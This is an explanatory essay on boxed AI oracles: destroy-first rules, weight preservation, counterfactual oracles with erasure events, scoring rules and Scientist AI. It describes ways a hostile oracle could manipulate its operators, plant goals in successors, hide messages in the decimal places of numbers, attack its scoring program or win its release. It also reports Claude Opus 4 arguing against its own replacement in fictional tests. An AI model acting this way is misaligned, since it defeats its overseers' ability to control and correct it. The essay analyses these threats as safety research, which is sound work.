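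An oracle might also care about copies of itself, or about a later AI that shares its goals. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a forum post about using oracles, gives the extreme example of an oracle that would rather the world were ruled by another AI than by its human operators. The post predicts that every output of such an oracle will be unhelpful and manipulative. This is probably too strong, since the oracle's best way to get a successor built may be to give people something they badly want.

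A commenter in the 2013 thread *AI box* argued that an AI facing destruction gains little from a few more lines of chat and should instead output the longest program it can that captures its goals, hoping somebody will run it. If the gatekeeper could build AIs and already shared some of the AI's goals, the AI might not need a program. It could list the goals it cared about most and accept destruction, because the gatekeeper's next AI would pursue them. The commenter added that an AI with mostly good goals could slip in a few bad ones, which the gatekeeper might adopt too.

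There is some evidence that AI models prefer successors that share their values. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that the company was about to take it offline and replace it. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the testers left it no other option. Because the scenarios were fictional and Opus 4 is now an old model, they are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want, but they make it harder to dismiss such a preference as something only forum participants would imagine.

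### Judging an answer from a system that no longer exists

A chemist who receives the oracle's design for a molecule after the oracle is destroyed runs the same trials as one who receives it before. The oracle could foresee those trials before its destruction, so destroying it first does not make a pass any better at distinguishing honest oracles from hostile ones.

The rule can reduce how many deceptive answers reach the chemists, though. Suppose that out of 100 oracles, 50 want to help patients, 30 care only about their reward before shutdown, and 20 want to harm people through the drug. Under the test-first order, the reward-seekers and the hostile oracles both submit deceptive answers, and all three groups pass 95 per cent of the time. An oracle that passes then has a 50 per cent chance of being honest. Under the destroy-first rule, suppose the reward-seekers have nothing to work for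 and write random letters, which never pass. On average, 47.5 honest oracles and 19 hostile ones still pass, so the chance that a passing oracle was honest rises to 71 per cent.

That would be a real improvement, but an operator can't calculate it without knowing how many oracles of each kind there are. The improvement comes entirely from the reward-seekers, and the trials are no better than before at detecting a drug from one of the 20 oracles that want to do harm.

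In return, the operator gives up the chance to ask follow-up questions. Suppose the design says to heat a mixture gently, and the chemists can't tell whether this means 40 degrees or 80. An honest oracle could have answered in a second. It might also have asked whether the drug must be safe for patients with kidney disease. Under the destroy-first rule, the oracle and the operator each have to guess what the other meant.

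Chemists normally design a drug over several rounds, changing the molecule after each failure. In an earlier example, an honest oracle designed a working drug 60 per cent of the time. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). The operator can get much of this benefit by asking for three designs at once. But the oracle can't use the first failure to improve the second design, and every extra design gives a hostile oracle more opportunity to choose a harmful one.

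Some checks depend on questions that the oracle can't see in advance. Suppose an oracle claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position. People could test the claim by playing Black and seeing whether the oracle keeps winning, and the oracle would only have to give one reply per turn. If it has to write its replies beforehand, it needs them for every line Black might choose. With 30 possible moves a turn for 20 turns, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines.

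Winning a few games would not prove that White can always win. In an interactive proof, a checker asks random questions that almost always expose a false claim, even when the prover has unlimited computing power. In 1990 Adi Shamir showed that such proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including which player can force a win in many games with a limited number of moves. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum post, proposes using a boxed AI this way to solve problems that people can state mathematically.

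Most of these proofs need several rounds, with each question coming after the previous answer. Under the destroy-first rule, a simple program has to ask the questions before the shutdown, and the operator reads only the record afterward. Cryptographers can often remove the rounds by computing the questions from the prover's own message. But the resulting proof is convincing only if the prover lacks the computing power to find a message that produces easy questions, and the operator can't be sure that a superintelligence lacks it.

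Programs can do some of the other checking before the shutdown. The operator can include a question about hidden harms in the original request and have the computer record the oracle's internal activity for a lie detector to examine later. Two oracles can debate the drug before the operator destroys both and reads the transcript. None of this lets the operator ask about an idea that occurs to them after the shutdown, or about a result that arrives in the second year of the trial.

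In Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, an operator with a new question can start another oracle as soon as the previous one has ended. But suppose the operator shows the new oracle the first design and the laboratory's report on the dead mice. If both oracles have the goal of getting the drug approved, the second can explain away the deaths, which the first had no chance to do. The operator is then back in a conversation with a hostile system, with each oracle sending one message.

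### What counts as destroyed

So far, "destroyed" has meant that the oracle is gone for good. But an AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Stopping the program leaves the file of weights on the disk, and anyone who has that file can copy it.

| What the operator does | What remains | How somebody could bring the oracle back |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the program | The weights, on the same computer | Start the program again |
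| Retires the model | The weights, in storage | Load the file |
| Deletes every copy of the weights | The training data, the code and the people who built it | Train a similar system |
| Deletes the data and code as well | The answer, and what people remember | Start from scratch, unless the answer explains how to build one |

Stopping the program is enough if the oracle cares only about its reward before shutdown and restarting it later would not add to that reward. But if the oracle cares about copies of itself and its weights are still stored, it can use its answer to make it more likely that somebody will load them.

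The participants in the 2013 thread also used "destroy" loosely. A gatekeeper typed "AI DESTROYED" to wipe out one AI after another, but planned, if several of them warned of the same distant danger, to hear the others and then "load the first one from backup" and let it out. The AIs had therefore lost less than the command implied, and a clever one might have guessed this.

AI companies now retire models regularly, but in November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One stated purpose is to be able to make past models available again. *Model deprecations*, which lists Anthropic's current and former models, defines a retired model as one no longer available for use and repeats Anthropic's hope of bringing past models back. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model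 Weight Preservation*, praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Retirement doesn't always make a model unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users could still talk to it, partly because many people were fond of it. In an interview about its retirement, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, where it now publishes the model's essays after reviewing but not editing them.

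OpenAI has also revived a model it had withdrawn. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. At the time, only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. The model remained available to software developers, and the announcement did not mention deleting it.

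Eight months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users were still campaigning for its return. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest version for developers on 23 October. One campaigner asked the company to publish the weights so that other people could run the model, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe.

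These companies were retiring old products rather than destroying a suspected enemy, and they had good reasons to keep the weights, including research. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to get itself restored. But OpenAI brought it back because people liked how it talked, and a cure for cancer would create far more pressure to restore a system.

### The temptation to rebuild

Suppose the drug works. Patients recover, the operator becomes rich, and people with other diseases ask the operator, who still has the training code, when the next cure will arrive.

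Before the first run, the operator thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the oracle was honest. They valued a second run at 1 if it was honest and put the harm at 20 if it was hostile. On average, a second run would lose 1.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20), so they decided to run the oracle once and never rebuild it. After the drug succeeded, they valued another run at 5, and the same calculation gave a gain of 2.5, so by their own figures they had good reason to abandon the plan and rebuild the oracle. Yet they had learned only how much the oracle could do and nothing about its aims, because a hostile oracle that wanted another run would also have supplied a good drug.

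Economists call this time inconsistency, when a plan that looks best at the start no longer looks best when it is time to carry it out. This matters because the oracle can predict the change. The AI in the 2013 thread that offered a superconductor and a possible cancer cure relied on people changing their minds in this way. Its plan can still work under the destroy-first rule because it depends on what people do after the AI is destroyed.

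Part of that plan seems doubtful. The AI intended its successors to revive and obey it, and another participant objected that an AI with such a loophole could hardly count as friendly. Developers who inspected the code before reusing it might also find the loophole. But even without a loophole, the temptation to rebuild would be just as strong, and a second run would let the oracle send a second message.

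Another participant in the thread predicted that if the AI supplied a cure for cancer, people would have "a huge incentive to at least keep playing this game with it", and might talk to it for longer the next time. *What's the problem with oracular AIs?* describes how owners could continue to loosen the restrictions. An AI that can write free text gives its owner more power than one that can only answer yes or no, and one that can hold a conversation or control a few machines gives still more. One owner might resist each step, but if several people have such an AI, anyone who keeps to the strict version will fall behind those who don't.

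The operator could try to make rebuilding impossible by deleting the weights, the data and the code before opening the answer, while they still don't know what it is worth. This works much better than a promise, because there is nothing left to reload afterwards. But the people who built the oracle would still know roughly how they did it, and other companies might have similar systems. If the oracle was honest, the operator would also lose a system that could have cured the next disease.

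A commenter in the 2013 thread went further, proposing that the gatekeeper commit in advance to wiping the chat server and the computer used for the conversation, and to taking enough flunitrazepam, a sedative that disrupts memory, to forget what the AI said. The commenter doubted that even this would remove every goal the AI had planted. The gatekeeper would also forget the AI's drug design.

A less drastic rule is that the operator could ask the question, but a separate group would decide whether anyone may build another oracle. This group would never read the answer and would earn nothing from it. Its members would feel some of the same pressure, since they would know, like everyone else, that the drug had worked. But they would not have spent a week reading the oracle's explanation of how much more it could do.

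### The moral objection

An operator who follows the rule creates a system more intelligent than any human, runs it for half an hour and deletes it, even if it was honest and did exactly what they asked. If the system can have experiences or interests, this may wrong it. Anthropic cites its uncertainty about the moral status of its models as one reason for preserving their weights and interviewing them before retirement.

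Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that retiring models disrespects them. The essay cites interviews in which many models, especially older Claude models, expressed a strong aversion to being retired. Newer models expressed much less, and Starlight suspects this shows they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developers. Starlight therefore treats both aversion and its absence as support for the same view, which makes the interviews hard to use as evidence. A model that has learned from human writing might also express a fear of death without feeling any, and Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias a model's replies.

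A participant in the 2013 thread thought that a kill switch would make escape easier, because many people, including the participant, would free the AI simply out of a sense of injustice. The destroy-first rule gives the oracle less opportunity to exploit such feelings, since nobody reads its plea until after the deletion, but the person who has to press the button may hesitate even without a plea.

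Storing the weights without running them would let the operator restore the oracle if people later learned that it was honest or had interests worth protecting. But an oracle that cares about its own return would then have a reason to influence whoever makes that decision, and its answer to the question about cancer is the only message it knows they will read.

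## Rewarding accuracy when nobody reads the answer

An oracle that cares only about its reward before shutdown has no incentive to manipulate an operator who reads the answer later, or to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose to fix this with a counterfactual oracle. On a small, random share of questions, in what they call an erasure event, a computer hides the answer from everyone and rewards the oracle for how accurately it predicted what happened.

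Suppose the operator asks how much profit a company will make next year, and the computer erases one answer in 100.

| Stage | Erased episode (1 in 100) | Read episode (99 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The oracle writes its answer | The oracle writes its answer |
| 2 | The computer hides the answer for good | The operator shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0 |
| 3 | The computer waits for the company's accounts | The operator reads the answer |
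| 4 | The computer scores the answer and rewards the oracle | People act on the answer, and nobody scores it |

The oracle must not know whether the operator will read its answer. If it knew that the operator would read the answer, it would expect a reward of 0 whatever it wrote, as under the plain destroy-first rule. Because any answer might go unread and be scored, the oracle does best by always writing one that would score well in that case.

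### The scoring rule

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as a product:

reward = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity the oracle has to predict, o is its answer, and S is a score for accuracy. I is 1 if the computer erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the oracle earns a reward for accuracy only when nobody reads the answer.

S has to be a proper scoring rule. For a question about a number, this means a forecaster gets the highest average score by reporting the average value they expect. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. Suppose the oracle thinks the company has a 2/3 chance of earning 4 and a 1/3 chance of earning 10, an average of 6. The average squared error is 8 if it answers 6, 9 if it answers 7, and 12 if it answers 4. If the computer instead penalized the distance between F and o, the oracle would do best by answering 4, and the operator would not learn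 of the chance of a much larger profit.

To see why squared error always works, let m be the average of F. For any answer o:

average of (F − o)² = average of (F − m)² + (m − o)²

The first term on the right measures how uncertain F is, and the oracle can't change it. The second term is 0 if o equals m and positive otherwise, so m is the best answer.

This proof fails if the answer can affect F, because the oracle could then improve its score by changing the outcome. In an erased episode, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect F. Let ε be the chance of an erasure, and let m now be the average of F given an erasure, which Armstrong and O'Rourke write as E(F | E). The oracle's average reward is then −ε × [(average of (F − m)² over erased episodes) + (m − o)²]. Making erasures rarer brings the average reward closer to zero, but the best answer is still m.

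Squared error is one of many proper rules. Any smooth function g whose graph curves upwards like a bowl gives another:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o)

The average of this score is the height, at m, of the line tangent to the bowl at o. Each tangent line lies below the bowl except where it touches it, so the average is highest when o equals m.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company would earn 6 if nobody published a prediction of its profit. If somebody publishes a prediction x, investors and customers react, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, the profit without publication. When the operator publishes this, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would instead look for a prediction that equals the resulting profit, which means solving x = 4.2 + 0.6x,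 and would answer 10.5.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies whose profits, when nobody read the oracle's prediction, ranged from 25 down to 0. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company as input and predicted that company's profit. It learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone read it.

The mean squared error fell to zero in erased episodes but not in read ones, because the network was predicting what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. By the formula above, even a network that has learned the unread profits perfectly misses the real profit by 30 per cent of the unread figure, which gives a mean squared error of about 19. The experiment confirms the derivation, but it does not test safety, because such a simple network could not have manipulated anyone.

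Rewarding an oracle after people have read its answer can have worse effects than replacing 6 with 10.5. Suppose the chance that a bank fails this month is 20 per cent plus 0.6 times the failure probability the oracle announces. The computer scores the announcement by squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0.

| Announced chance of failure | Real chance after the announcement | Average squared error |
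|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only announcement that is still true after people hear it is 50 per cent, but it gets the worst score. The oracle scores best by exaggerating in either direction, because this makes the bank's fate easier to predict. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model of this kind to show that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs other rules that do not. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) also distinguishes the prediction that scores best from the one that comes true when announced.

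*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy, in which predictors compete and one's gain is another's loss. Making the bank easier to predict would help all of them, so none would gain an advantage over the others. The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem because it is scored only when nobody hears its announcement. If the bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing when nobody announces anything, the oracle answers 30 per cent.

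### Whether the unread answer is the useful one

Once the operator publishes the oracle's answer of 30 per cent, the bank's real chance of failure is 38 per cent. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* raises this gap as an objection to counterfactual questions in general. An operator who asks a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong situation.

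For warnings, though, the oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. Suppose a counterfactual oracle predicts that a flood will kill 200 people. The town evacuates and nobody dies, which makes the prediction wrong but very useful. If the oracle had to be right after people read its answer, it might have no correct answer, because people would leave if it predicted 200 deaths and stay if it predicted none.

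A cautious investor in the company would like to know both numbers. The method in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* starts with the outcome that would occur if the oracle gave no information, then adds the outcomes that would follow if people acted on the answer so far. Predictions of 6, 7.8 and 8.88 lead to profits of 7.8, 8.88 and about 9.53, and the sequence approaches 10.5. If people react no more strongly to a range than to the numbers in it, the oracle reports the range from 6 to 10.5.

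A fixed rule of this kind leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but the answer can depend heavily on the starting point. In the paper's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and if the oracle announced 10, 80 or 90 per cent, that figure would become the true chance. If the oracle gives no information, the chance is 40 per cent. This is below the tipping point at 80, so the smallest consistent answer includes 10 per cent but neither 80 nor 90. A second version of the rule includes all three and gives the founder a range from 10 to 90 per cent.

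### Which questions qualify

The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers a computer can score automatically. The operator must define the quantity precisely and name a source for the result in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

The operator's request for a new cancer drug does not qualify, because scoring the design would require making the molecule and giving it to patients. The oracle's answer would then affect the world even if nobody had read it, and a hostile design could cause harm during the episodes that are supposed to be isolated.

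A forecast about drugs that chemists have already designed can qualify. Suppose they have eight molecules, and the operator asks what share of patients would be alive two years after taking each one. If an erasure occurs, the laboratory picks one molecule at random and runs the trial, and the computer scores only that forecast. The oracle doesn't know which molecule the laboratory would pick, so it should forecast all eight accurately. In the other 99 of every 100 episodes, the operator reads all eight forecasts and starts with the most promising drug. Damage that appears after thirty years is still a problem, because scoring a forecast of it would take thirty years.

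The oracle can also choose which outcome to forecast, but then the scoring rule must reward the right choice as well as an honest probability. Suppose a trial has three possible results, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the operator asks for the most likely one and its probability. With g(o) = o² in the general formula, honest reports on the three results score 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 on average, so the oracle names the most likely result. Minus the squared error is also a proper rule for a fixed question, but here the same reports would score −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16 on average, so the oracle would name the least likely result.

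In *Contest*, a 2019 forum post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entry suggests a way to get something closer to a drug design. Here, the chemists would commit to searching for a drug for ten years if the computer erased the oracle's answer, and to writing down the best design they found at the end. The oracle would try to predict that document. In most episodes the answer isn't erased, so the operator would read today what the chemists would otherwise have written in ten years. The chemists use their judgement to write the document, but nobody has to judge the oracle's answer, because a computer can compare the two texts.

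The same participant then pointed out that a hostile AI could take control during those ten years in the unread world and write the document itself. An oracle with no hostile aims would faithfully predict the AI's message and deliver it to the present. If people used oracles to pass messages back in stages, a message from an AI decades ahead could reach the present too. Another participant replied that such an AI might not care to spend effort in its own world to influence one where the erasure never happened. A precaution raised in the discussion is to stop using ten-year oracles for ten years after any erasure. This would prevent messages from travelling back in stages, but an AI that arose within those ten years could still send its message back one step.

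Armstrong and O'Rourke have a related rule against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. In *Oracle paper*, someone suggested telling the oracle to assume that all its future answers would go unread too. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a very strange world. If one answer in 100 is erased, three erasures in a row happen once in a million, and the operator would probably be frustrated enough to behave oddly. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid asking again.

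### Incentive without ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, check the design with diagrams whose arrows show what affects what. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from it to the system's reward. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow leads from the answer to the world, because people read the answer, and another leads from the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer matches what happens. The oracle therefore has both a reason and a way to influence the world, for example by predicting a company's bankruptcy and frightening off its investors.

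Each kind of episode removes one of these arrows. When the operator reads the answer, the reward is always 0, so the world can't affect the reward. When the computer hides the answer, the world still affects the reward, but the answer can't affect the world. The oracle therefore can't influence events in the episodes where it has an incentive to. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does, with only the second affecting the reward.

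The conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that certain sequences of moves in a Super Mario game can make it run arbitrary code, which a player could in principle use to change the score directly. A diagram based on the designers' understanding of the game would have no arrow for this. The analysis also assumes that the system considers only what its choice causes, so it doesn't cover an oracle that treats its own answer as evidence about what similar oracles have done.

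### Rare rewards and messages found by chance

A critic of the design argued in 2019 that a system learning from these rewards would learn very slowly. If one answer in 100 is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. The zeros from read episodes don't change which answer is best on average, but there are 99 of them for every useful score. The critic added that while the system was still trying things out, it might produce a message that persuaded its readers to release it.

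Developers can partly remedy the slow learning by skipping the read episodes, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did in their experiment, instead of recording them as zeros, and by training the system on past data first. The critic accepted this but thought it reduced the proposal to ordinary practice, in which developers train a model in isolation and then use it. A defender answered that random erasures improve on that practice because any question might be scored, which makes the scored questions a fair sample of the real ones, and because the system keeps learning as the world changes. Neither remedy helps an operator who asks one question and then destroys the oracle, since almost all the learning would have to happen beforehand.

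The objection about an accidental message is weaker. There are about 10¹⁴³ ways to fill 100 characters with letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if a great many messages could persuade someone to release an AI, a system typing at random would almost certainly never produce one. The danger would be real only if training pushed the system towards such messages. The critic later agreed that nothing in the design obviously does this.

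Erasures also help if the operator might mistakenly read an answer before the shutdown. A 1 in 1,000 chance of this was enough to make the last section's oracle prefer an escape message. Suppose a good answer earns 0.8 in an erased episode. If one episode in 100 is erased, a good answer is worth 0.008 on average, while the escape message is worth at most 0.001. The good answer is better as long as erasures happen more often than about once in 800 episodes. Erasures therefore have to be rare enough not to waste too many answers, but more common than security lapses. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, an early draft of Armstrong's work, also concludes that this design tolerates a slightly imperfect implementation.

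The calculation assumes that the oracle must give either a good answer or an escape message, but a long text could include both. Even a number could carry a message from its tenth decimal place onward with almost no loss of accuracy, so the operator should round it.

### Attacks on the scoring system

An oracle that can't influence the company might still influence the computer that scores it. Nobody is allowed to look at the answer in an erased episode, so nobody would notice if it exploited a bug in the scoring program to get full marks. This was the main difficulty raised in the same critic's discussion. The design therefore needs a scoring computer that can resist manipulation, even though it no longer needs a person who can.

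The best defence is to make the machine very simple. A program that subtracts one number from another and squares the result gives an attacker little to exploit, and people can prove that it does nothing else. Comparing a predicted document with a real one is much harder. A participant in *Contest* who wanted to score predicted forum posts with a machine-learning model admitted that the oracle might write text that attacked the model, and suggested a simpler comparison in that case. This limits the design in practice, because the answers that would help the operator most are the hardest to score safely.

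In Holtman's version, the designers change the oracle's model of the world so that people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would be most accurate in that imaginary world and displays it in the real one, so no real answers have to be erased. However, the oracle has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, which it never observes. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that gave them as little relevant information as a blank screen would.

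### Systems that care about more than their score

The reward works only on an oracle whose goal is to get it. Like the plain destroy-first rule, the reward does not restrain an oracle that has goals for what happens after its shutdown, including how well a nearly identical successor does on a similar question.

In the last section's example, 50 of the 100 oracles want to help patients, 30 care only about their reward before shutdown and 20 want to do harm. Erasures give the 30 a reason to be accurate instead of writing random letters. If a computer can score the answers, and answers from all three groups pass 95 per cent of the time, the chance that a passing answer is useful rises from 71 to 80 per cent. The 20 hostile oracles don't care about the small amount of reward they lose in the occasional erased episode.

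One sceptic objected that such designs depend on "winning a game of engineering cleverness" against a superintelligence. Someone answered that this describes all of AI safety. The sceptic replied that a good proposal should make the system less likely to work against people in the first place.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues are trying to build an AI of that kind. Their Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true and is supposed to have no preference about what happens. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, borrows from the counterfactual oracle. People would ask the AI how likely an event is, assuming the AI's answer has no influence on the world, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. A second copy would then judge whether showing people the answer might cause harm. Neither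 copy would remember earlier questions.

Asking the AI to assume its answer will be erased is easier than actually erasing it, but it creates a problem. Calculating a probability given X requires dividing by the probability of X, so the result is undefined if X is impossible. If the AI is certain that people will read its answer, any number fits the question equally well, and a hidden goal could determine which number it gives. Actually erasing some answers avoids this problem because erasure then has a nonzero probability.

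*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies the remedy during training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward or select it for what happens after people use its predictions. If they later record those events, they can use the records only as data for a new training run. The counterfactual oracle keeps learning from actual outcomes on questions where nobody read its answer, whereas this predictor gets no feedback from its own use.

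The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. For the company, it can estimate the profit that would follow each possible announcement. Separate software, called a scaffold, then looks for an announcement that would remain true once made, which here is 10.5. If there are several, as for the start-up, the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The people who write these rules therefore determine which self-fulfilling prediction is chosen. The scaffold withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

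This approach could also cover questions that a computer can't score. The training data would record most text as "someone wrote X", and the predictor would estimate separately whether X is true. An operator could ask for the probability that a drug causes damage after thirty years, without waiting thirty years to reward the answer. The estimate's accuracy would depend on the data and on how well the predictor applies the distinction between what people write and what is true to subjects where it has seen few established facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test.

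Training on a fixed set of data does not by itself rule out manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that a model trained only on historical data might still use its influence once it is in a position to affect outcomes. Bengio and colleagues answer with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

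They argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to underestimate harm on 30 separate questions, with an even chance each time, about one predictor in a billion would do so by accident. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards the effects of a prediction. They do not measure either number in a working system, so the theorem only shows what follows if both are small. They also leave out misuse, honest mistakes and data deliberately chosen to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

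The argument for a small R applies to harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause, such as a takeover that depends on many false assurances. But if the operator relies on a single estimate that a drug is safe, one error may be enough to get a bad drug approved. Dangerous predictors may then not be rare, because they wouldn't have to make a long series of coordinated errors.
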